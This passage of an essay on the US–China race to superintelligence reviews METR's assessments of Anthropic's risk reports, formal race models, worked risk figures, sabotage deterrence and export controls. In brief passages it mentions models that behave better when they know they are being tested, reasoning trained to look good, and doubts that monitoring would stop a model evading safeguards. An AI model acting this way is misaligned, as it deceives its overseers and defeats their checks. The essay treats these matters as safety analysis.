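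On 20 October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

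The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions after hearing its comments.

They gave more credit to limited capability because it is the easiest reassurance to check. A model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is safe whatever its aims are. To rely on a model's alignment, evaluators have to know its aims, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic listed this among the limits of its own assessment. To rely on safeguards, they have to know that the safeguards would stop a model that was trying to get round them. METR thought the evidence on alignment was inadequate and had doubts about the monitoring, so the case for safety depended mostly on limited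 capability.

The same reasoning appears in earlier reviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on the limited capabilities of two older models. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's report of February 2026, METR agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research, because the model could not do so, but said that Anthropic's own evidence was not enough to establish this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, METR still judged the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

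This is a serious problem for premise 4. The best evidence that a leading American project is safe is that its models are still too weak to be very dangerous, and the purpose of a race is to make them stronger. A good safety record in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that a project would be safe when it is close to superintelligence. The same applies to a Chinese project, whose models are also safe partly because they are limited.

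Competition also makes a project harder to check. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim is reasonable for a competitor, but the redactions leave outsiders less able to judge whether the conclusions are right. A government project with military secrecy, like the one Harris and Harris proposed, would probably publish even less.

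Ordinary mistakes matter too. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several that Anthropic disclosed in August. In one case, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without restrictions or monitoring. In another, Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. It had also repeatedly given its grading system access to the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of showing what it is doing. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these failures, and other companies may have had worse ones. But these happened at one of the two highest-graded companies, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported around that time that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier.

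### The formal model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives the standard mathematical account of why competitors take fewer precautions. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

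Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one is ahead by an amount *L*. The leader chooses safety *s*. The follower now has two options:

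- It can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it.
- It can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *L*, which is worth about *s* − *L*.

The follower does better by cutting corners if *s* − *L* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* greater than *L*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to *L*/*e*, with a maximum of 1, without giving the follower a reason to cut corners. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, its safety level rises to 0.5. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution. If the teams are level, any enmity reduces safety to zero.

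The effect of the number of teams is clearest in the version where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of *n* teams then chooses a safety level of *m*/(*ne*), again up to a maximum of 1, where *m* is the highest capability a team could have. If *m* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and four teams each choose 0.25. With more competitors, each team is less likely to win with its precautions in place, so it gives up more of them. A higher *m* makes the race safer because the outcome then depends more on skill than on risk-taking.

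The most surprising result is that disaster is more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams and the same values, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if nobody knows anyone's capability and averages about 67 per cent if everybody knows everyone's. Teams without this information choose a middling level of safety, while teams that have it sometimes discover that they are nearly equal and then abandon almost all their precautions.

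Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager revisited this result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). In their model, a team that is slightly ahead is more likely to win but may still lose. They find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead makes a bigger difference to the odds of winning. They also find that whether openness helps depends partly on how close the teams are, because teams that learn they are close compete harder and cut safety, while teams that learn they are far apart have less reason to hurry.

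The value of openness between America and China is therefore uncertain. If American companies showed China their unreleased models, its leaders might decide that they had lost the race, or they might become alarmed and start one. Governments do not always relax when they discover they are ahead, as the American missile build-up showed.

In both models, precautions slow a team down. In practice, some precautions have benefits that offset the delay, since customers want reliable products and engineers work faster with systems that do what they ask. Amodei relies on a similar idea in his "Race to the Top". The modelled race is also a single contest with no government to set rules. The models' probabilities are not forecasts for real laboratories, but the models do show that a team that is careful by temperament can still cut its precautions because of which rival is behind it. A developer's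 caution in easier conditions may therefore not last.

### Spending a lead on caution

The formal model also supports racing advocates' best reply, which Aschenbrenner gave to the worry about haste. A larger lead allows the leader to be safer, so a country that cares about safety should want to be far ahead.

A second argument is that safety research depends on having advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument before rejecting the case for racing. Researchers cannot easily tell whether a method that controls a weak system will also control a strong one, and strong systems may be able to do much of the research themselves. If so, a pause today would achieve little, and it would be better to develop AI quickly now and pause later, when the systems are good enough to help and the danger is close.

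This plan is coherent, but it works only if the leader later stops. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, which planned to build an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports, never gave it the promised fifth of the company's computing power. A country's lead also may not give its leading company much time. If a second American company is a few weeks behind the first, the first can pause for only those few weeks before the second catches up, however far behind China is.

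Amodei proposed ways to deal with this in autumn 2026. In September, Amodei wrote that companies should slow the improvement of AI's capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit might require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds its successor faster than people can check the work. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic.

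The wait is a modest way of using a lead. Because it would be law, no American company would lose ground to another by obeying it, but America's lead over China would shrink. Suppose America is six months ahead. Two waits of 90 days, or three of 60, would use up the whole lead if China kept going at full speed. The actual loss might be smaller, since China would have less to copy during each wait and companies would spend some of that time on testing anyway.

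The main dispute is over how much a few months can improve safety. Amodei thinks that with the right choices the risks can become "very small", though never zero. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that things will go well if everyone does their job.

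The case for staying ahead is strong if the remaining safety problems need only months of careful work, because even a small lead could give enough time to solve them. If they need ten years, no lead that America could realistically gain would be enough. METR's doubts about today's methods make it harder to believe that months would suffice, but they do not rule it out, particularly if AI systems speed up safety research as much as they have sped up mathematics.

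Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, America should resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". This fallback is a form of the defensive argument, but Lifland would turn to it only after seeking an agreement, and would still try to minimize speed.

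It also matters who decides when a leading developer should give up some of its lead for safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. One item on Calvin's list was Anthropic's comment, after the White House accord in September, that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. Taken literally, the comment would rule out any precaution that made a company lose first place.

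### Adding up the risks

Some invented figures show how these points combine. Suppose an unhurried Chinese project has a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If America abstains and the chance that China builds superintelligence is *p*, the total risk is 0.30 × *p*.

If America races, suppose it finishes first 70 per cent of the time, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Otherwise China finishes first, and because it has had to hurry, its risk is 40 per cent. The total is:

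0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.225

Racing therefore lowers the total risk only if 0.30 × *p* is more than 0.225, that is, if *p* is above 0.75. The American project in this illustration is twice as safe as an unhurried Chinese one, yet racing is a mistake unless China is more than 75 per cent likely to build superintelligence after an American halt. If *p* is 0.5, abstaining leaves a 15 per cent risk and racing raises it to 22.5 per cent. If China is certain to build it, racing cuts the risk from 30 per cent to 22.5 per cent.

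The threshold is high for two reasons. By racing, America adds a risk of its own in the cases where China would never have built anything. It also makes the Chinese project more dangerous in the cases where China wins anyway. The result is sensitive to the figures:

| Change to the illustration | Total risk if America races | Racing is safer only if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 0.75 |
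| China does not hurry, so its risk stays at 30% | 19.5% | 0.65 |
| America finishes first 90% of the time | 17.5% | 0.58 |
| Haste raises America's own risk to 20% | 26% | 0.87 |
| Haste raises America's own risk to 26% | 30.2% | No value of *p* |

In the last row, the American project is still safer than the unhurried Chinese one, with a risk of 26 per cent against 30, but racing increases the risk even if China is certain to build superintelligence.

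Using the same figures, suppose that waiting cuts America's chance of finishing first from 70 to 60 per cent. Waiting still lowers the total risk if it brings the risk from America's own project down from 15 per cent to below about 11. That condition is not very demanding, which is why someone who accepts the case for racing can also support Amodei's proposal.

The illustration favors racing by assuming that a successful first project removes all danger from later ones, which depends on whether the winner can stop them. It also treats *p* as known, although there is little evidence about what China would do after a halt.

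### If the rival would keep control

In the illustration so far, a Chinese superintelligence that stays under control counts as harmless. Someone whose main fear is Chinese domination would count it as a disaster, or close to one. Let *d* be how bad Chinese domination would be compared with losing control, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (equally bad), and assume that China would dominate others if it finished first and kept control.

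An unhurried Chinese project keeps control 70 per cent of the time, so abstaining now has an expected loss of *p* × (0.30 + 0.70*d*). If America races, China finishes first and keeps control 18 per cent of the time, so racing has an expected loss of 0.225 + 0.18*d*. Racing is better if *p* is above about 0.48 when *d* is 0.5, or above about 0.41 when *d* is 1. Fear of domination is therefore a much stronger reason to race than fear of an accident, at least for anyone who trusts America with the same power. People in other countries might assign some loss to an American victory too.

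When *d* is 1, the advocate needs evidence about what Chinese leaders would do with the power, and evidence about DeepSeek's safeguards or Alibaba's grades is irrelevant.

This version also permits far more danger from the American project. With *p* at 0.75 and the other figures as before, someone who fears only accidents should stop racing once America's own risk of catastrophe goes above 15 per cent, while someone who thinks Chinese domination would be equally bad should continue until it reaches about 64 per cent. The variable *d* is what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call enmity, and their model predicts that each side takes fewer precautions the worse it thinks the other's victory would be. Chinese leaders who feared American domination just as much could justify the same risk in their own project.

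## Whether building first stops the rival, and what else could

Building superintelligence first does not by itself stop China from building it second. In the previous illustration, the total risk from racing was 22.5 per cent, assuming that a safe American success removes all danger from China's project. Suppose instead that after such a success China still builds its own superintelligence half the time, with the 30 per cent risk of an unhurried project. America succeeds safely in 59.5 per cent of cases, so this adds about 9 percentage points and brings the total to about 31 per cent. Abstaining leaves a risk of 30 per cent if China is certain to build, and less if it is not, so with these figures racing always makes a catastrophe more likely.

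If China is certain to build superintelligence after an American halt, racing lowers the risk only if America, having won the race, stops China at least 58 per cent of the time. If China is 80 per cent likely to build it, the required figure rises to 92 per cent. America could also make a later Chinese project safer by sharing its methods. If that cut the project's risk from 30 per cent to 10, racing would carry a total risk of about 25.5 per cent, and would be safer than halting if China was more than 85 per cent likely to build after a halt. Someone who mainly fears Chinese domination could hardly accept sharing those methods.

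### What stopping the rival would take

To stop China, the winner would need a decisive strategic advantage, the will to use it, and time to act before China caught up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of military lead that AI might bring. A country with "subnuclear dominance" might have a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's infrastructure, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation, and only such a country could simply order China to stop.

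History gives some reason to doubt that a country with the lead would be willing to use it to stop a rival. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it never attempted the preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed. In the early 1960s it considered crippling China's nuclear programme and again held back. Aschenbrenner hoped to repeat the bargain that limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but that bargain worked mainly on smaller countries. The Soviet Union and China, the rivals America feared most, already had the bomb when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the treaty let them keep it.

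An advocate could reply that America's early atomic monopoly was never decisive. The United States had few bombs in the late 1940s, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Superintelligence might offer ways to stop a rival without killing anyone, and a president would be more willing to use them.

The winner might also have little time before rivals catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a series of numbered levels. They think dominating a rival may take a large gap, such as level 30 against level 15, whereas advocates of racing seem to imagine that at some level a lead of one is enough. They see several reasons why a leader might never gain such a large lead. Advancing the frontier gets harder, while followers can train their models on the leader's outputs. Spies can steal the finished system. On a separate five-level scale of security, where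 the top level would keep out the most capable states, AI companies are generally thought to reach level two or three. Slow progress in robotics could also delay the mass production of weapons, and mass production may matter more in war than having the cleverest designs.

AI that rapidly improves itself could still open a large gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that rapid self-improvement also makes loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no country would have the advantage. They add that later systems could go wrong even if the first one is safe, so the winner would have to keep control of its own AI for as long as it restrained everyone else's.

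Turning even a large lead in AI into power would take work. Jacob Stokes argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, that a country would still have to apply AGI to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and that this might sometimes be unworkable. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) allows that an early lead might fade, as leads in earlier general-purpose technologies did, or might reinforce itself until it became decisive.

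### What the winner might do

Advocates of racing have said little about how the winner would stop its rival. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both propose combining superior power with an offer of shared benefits, which amounts to coercion with a reward for giving in. Harris and Harris want to sabotage foreign projects while America builds its own. A winner could also impose a non-proliferation regime, backed by the threat of force, that tracked advanced chips and inspected large data centres everywhere. As better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for superintelligence, inspectors would have to check smaller and smaller facilities.

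Alignment researchers have discussed a more drastic version, which they call a pivotal act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the term for an action that greatly improves humanity's long-term prospects, usually by preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI. His standard example is an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He does not recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take. In a 2022 essay he argued that nobody had found an act that would stop everyone else and that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous. If he is right, premise 3 makes premise 4 harder to satisfy, because America would have little reason to trust an AI that could stop China.

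Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected that same year to planning such an act at all. He argued that a laboratory that intends to shut down the others gives them good reason to fear and obstruct it, and that its own staff may distrust one another. Critch preferred to reach the same result through many institutions, including governments. A state that planned a pivotal act would alarm its rivals even more than a laboratory would, because it already has an army.

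Secrecy would not entirely solve this problem, since a rival can guess how a decisive advantage would be used. Reassurance might help. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States show other governments that it would not use powerful AI to "trample" them, which might be enough to keep them from going to war. But if the United States meant to stop China's project, it could promise only to leave China alone in other respects, and Chinese leaders would have to believe that a country able to dominate them would keep that promise.

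### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would give anyone a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, he argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. A country that became vastly richer through AI still could not invade North Korea safely.

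To escape this, the owner of a superintelligence would have to destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once or block nearly all of them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely:

- **A disarming first strike** would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles, and hit them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The rival could add decoys and cut its command systems off from outside networks.
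- **A near-perfect defence** would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably. If it succeeded, the rival could still smuggle small bombs into the country or send them by undersea drone. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. China might well care more about keeping its AI programme than America would about closing it. If American leaders believed that a Chinese accident could kill everyone, they might accept just as much risk as China, and their attempt to prevent an AI catastrophe could cause a nuclear war.

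Fearon's argument works best against conquest, or against any plan that requires near-certainty of disarming the rival. It is weaker against covert sabotage, which America could attempt without disarming China first. His countermeasures also take time, so if one country's AI improved enormously in a few months, its rival might not manage to hide more warheads or secure its command systems. Fearon also excludes some capabilities from the start. He likens unlimited speculation about AGI to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go, and grants that he would have no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals. That exclusion will not reassure people who expect superintelligence to be far beyond human understanding.

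If Fearon is right, superintelligence would not let America force China to stop, or let China rule America. For the domination version of the argument, building first would then fail as a remedy, but there would also be much less reason to fear Chinese domination. The loss-of-control version would be in a worse position, because a Chinese accident could still be catastrophic and America would have no reliable way to prevent it.

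### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this and put their survival first. They say a country has no strong reason to race unless these assumptions hold, but that the same assumptions mean it would have to get past three successive dangers to win.

#### War

The first danger is that the rival attacks before the project is finished. If China's leaders saw an American project as a threat to their country's survival, they might strike data centres or chip factories with conventional missiles or cyberattacks, hoping America would not answer with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

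China might steal the research instead. This gives America a dilemma: if spies can get in, China keeps up, and if they cannot, China has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out:

1. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then America would have no Chinese race to fear.
2. America might hide its progress, but the project would need huge data centres, and China could watch its energy use, suppliers and researchers.
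3. China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and America would have no lead to spend on safety.

The reasoning is weakest on the first of these. America might race because it expects, as Aschenbrenner did, that China will grasp the importance of superintelligence later, and hopes to finish before then. Chinese leaders might also be neither ignorant nor panicked. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller points out that if they were pursuing a fast-follow strategy, they might be content to let America reach AGI first. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. They would then have good reason to spy but little reason to attack.

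American nuclear weapons would also still work while the project was under way, so a Chinese attack could be suicidal. The best-known preventive attacks on weapons programmes, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, were on countries without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project but did not attack it. However, the Soviet Union was then America's ally against Germany, and its leaders could expect to build their own bomb before America could destroy them. A government that expected to become permanently helpless would have less to lose by attacking.

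Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on RAND exercises in which participants discussed how the American government should respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Officials who publicly claim that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world are therefore encouraging the belief most likely to provoke an attack.

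#### Loss of control

Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control would be both more likely and more damaging with an AI that could provide a decisive advantage, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. Such an AI would have to be far better than rival systems, which suggests that it improved very quickly, leaving developers little time to find new methods of control.

A country might instead pull ahead slowly. Katzke and Futerman think a slow lead is less likely to produce a decisive advantage, since rivals would see it coming and intervene, and the technology would spread in the meantime. Their argument is reasonable but incomplete, because chip controls might keep a rival behind for years.

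Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research is useful only to developers who can stop. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as an AI's capability stays below the highest level people know how to handle. Developers can use tests to learn that they are about to pass that level, but this doesn't help if competition prevents them from slowing down.

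#### Power at home

The third danger is that power becomes concentrated within America, even if America wins and keeps control of the superintelligence. Whoever directed it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country as well as over China, and a coup would become much easier. Katzke and Futerman argue that democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people, and that a race leaves too little time and openness to design anything better. This danger undermines the usual reason for wanting America to win, which is that it is a democracy.

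In the earlier calculation, if Chinese domination would be as bad as losing control, racing was the better choice when China was more than about 41 per cent likely to build superintelligence after a halt. That figure is based on a controlled American superintelligence being harmless. If an American one would be a quarter as bad as losing control, because it might end in rule by a few, the threshold rises to about 55 per cent. If it would be half as bad, the threshold is about 70 per cent. An advocate of racing can reply that American courts, elections and soldiers who refuse illegal orders offer better protection than anything in China. That is a good reason to treat an American victory as less bad than a Chinese one, but it does not justify treating it as harmless.

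#### How far the critique goes

Katzke and Futerman show that an advocate who assumes a decisive advantage when describing what America would gain must also assume it when estimating the dangers. They do not show that racing is worse than letting China build superintelligence alone, since a country that abstains while its rival continues faces many of the same dangers. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether both countries can hold back. They argue that each would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

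Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar position by changing the scores in a simple table. In the usual case for racing, a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races, so racing is better whatever the rival does. They lower the score for a mutual race to 1 because of the dangers, and the score for racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage may never come. A country then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. This result depends on the tie between racing alone and mutual restraint, since only the order of the scores matters. A leader who still thought racing alone was slightly better would race. Even in their version, a country whose rival is certain to race gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. They decline to say what that country should do, partly because human extinction might be far worse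 than a rival's victory.

### Deterrence by sabotage

According to premise 5, nothing else works as well as building first. If building first might only delay China, a fair comparison has to include other measures that cause delay.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that countries deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country would begin by spying on its rival's project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail, move on to open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, and then bomb data centres. It could escalate further by threatening targets unrelated to AI.

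They think this situation already exists, because data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and a hacker or an insider could still get in. They reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because China would probably attack or try to sabotage it. Unlike Fearon, they think AI might make a nuclear deterrent ineffective. They also expect that people would lose control by default if AI were left to improve itself at full speed. Sabotage would therefore guard against both dangers that people call "unsafe".

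The main difficulty with MAIM is knowing when to attack. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that progress will consist of many small steps, with no obvious threshold. Each country would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and could start a war over a misunderstanding. He also thinks the threat is not credible, since neither country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to block the attack. Mazarr adds that the Cold War comparison is misleading. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first.

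Hendrycks and colleagues offer partial answers. Spies could learn a good deal from researchers' phones and office messages. Countries could agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centres away from cities, and let AI inspectors check a site without revealing its secrets. Fully automated AI research would be a plausible trigger, and it is a more definite event than the arrival of superintelligence. But the shift from partly to fully automated research is gradual, and satellite images can't distinguish the two.

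Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any such standoff to be temporary. Sabotage does not stop people from improving algorithms, and eventually developers may not need large data centres. If better computer security made covert sabotage impossible, countries could only use missiles. They also worry that countries would train AI to outwit and overpower rivals, which may be a bad way to make it safe. But they think deterrence could give safety researchers more time, and they cannot say whether it is more likely than a race to lead to nuclear war.

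The American government has no settled policy on most of this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) identifies a significant gap in American strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of American AI, and suggests committing in advance to responses such as sanctions. In *Superpowers and AGI*, CNAS recommends running an exercise to test when and how America might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), presents the report as proposing strikes. The report's list of recommendations contains no such proposal, but a Chinese official could easily read the exercise that way.

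Agreed rules might make force less dangerous. Miles Brundage, in the RAND collection, distinguishes a preventive strike from a threat to punish a breach of clearly defined safety standards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, takes the second approach. It treats narrow military attacks on superintelligence projects as a last resort once diplomacy has failed, and according to its notes, any attack should end when the threat is gone. The parties would already have defined a breach in writing, though they would still have to agree that one had occurred.

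### Preparing not to be first

Several RAND researchers would rather make the race less dangerous than try to win or stop it. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI might tempt states to go to war to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. Mueller notes that a country that already had AGI might attack to preserve its lead. If America won the race and then bombed China's data centres, it would be doing just that, so premise 3 is a plan for preventive attack if it relies on force.

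Mueller sorts the ways to avert such attacks into three groups. A country can protect its AI with better defences, hidden sites and spare capacity, so that an attack would achieve little. It can threaten to retaliate, although this is difficult if nobody can prove who was behind a cyberattack or an assassination. Or it can offer openness and shared technology, so that the rival prefers peace. Protection is expensive up front and may slow the country's own AI work, and a single weak point may still be enough for an attacker.

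Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, build on the idea of protection. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals acquire. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it. Mazarr proposes something similar, with formal promises between rivals not to attack each other's AI, better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and broad preparation for AI-related emergencies.

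These plans address the fear of domination well if AI advances gradually, because a country that can withstand its rival's lead does not have to be first. Mazarr expects gradual, uneven progress, but Anthropic's pace of development doubled in late 2026, which makes that less certain. A sudden jump could overwhelm defences that were adequate a few months earlier. The plans protect much less against loss of control. Resilience would help with limited accidents, but a country could not withstand an uncontrolled system more powerful than every army, wherever it was built.

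They also conflict with deterrence by sabotage. Mueller and Mazarr want data centres that can survive an attack, while Hendrycks and colleagues want understandings against fortifying them, because their form of deterrence depends on every project being vulnerable. A government that fortified its data centres while relying on this deterrence would weaken the threat meant to hold its rival back.

### Export controls

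The United States could also slow China by denying it chips, without fighting or building superintelligence itself. The Biden administration introduced broad controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the controls partly to a few officials and advisers, including Jason Matheny, a former researcher on existential risk at Oxford.

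Controls can change whether racing or abstaining is less risky. If they reduced the chance that China builds superintelligence after an American halt from 90 per cent to 60, the risk from abstaining would fall from 27 per cent to 18. That is lower than the 22.5 per cent risk from racing, even if a victorious America always stops China. The same controls might also help America win a race, so a full comparison would have to adjust the risk from racing too.

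Hendrycks and colleagues propose tighter controls on chips. Each sale would require a licence, inspectors would check that the chips are where the buyer said, and the chips would report their location and disable themselves if moved to a forbidden country. These measures are designed mainly to keep AI from terrorists and small hostile states. They would work less well against China, which is developing its own chips.

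Chinese companies have also adapted. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, American controls are a large part of why China has concentrated on spreading cheap, openly released models that are close to the frontier. China can also retaliate through its hold on raw materials, magnets and batteries. In the domination version of the argument, controls are therefore a mixed success, because they hold back China's best systems but encourage it to compete for influence elsewhere. If the fear is an accident with superintelligence, a China that spreads weaker AI widely is much less worrying than one that devotes all its chips to a single huge project.

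Chip controls give America time, and their value depends on how America uses it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing competitors as one of a racing country's two priorities, so China has little reason to see the controls as a safety measure while American companies hurry ahead. If America slowed down too, it could use the extra years for safety research and negotiation. Otherwise, American companies might reach the dangerous systems with a longer lead, and America would still have to stop China afterwards.

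## When racing is a state's best choice

Whether America or China should race depends partly on how the other would respond. Game theorists model this choice by giving each country two options, racing or holding back, and a score for each of the four combinations. How each country ranks the four combinations determines whether an agreement to hold back could last.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

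Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray they do worse than if both had kept quiet. Applied to AI, the scores might look like this, with America's first:

| | China holds back | China races |
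|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **America races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave these scores for the usual case for racing. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Promises don't help, because each country would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

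In a trust dilemma, each country prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **America races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint is now stable, meaning that neither country gains by changing course alone. Mutual racing is stable too, so each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these scores, America should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that China will too.

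An advocate who says that America must race only because China would otherwise build superintelligence is describing a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, America would race even if China were certain to hold back, so fear of a Chinese project could not be its reason. Katzke and Futerman also concluded that the race is a trust dilemma. Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty mixes the two games. He cited the incentive to race ahead, which is characteristic of a prisoner's dilemma, and the fear that others will act on that incentive, which can ruin an agreement in either game.

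### How much risk changes the game

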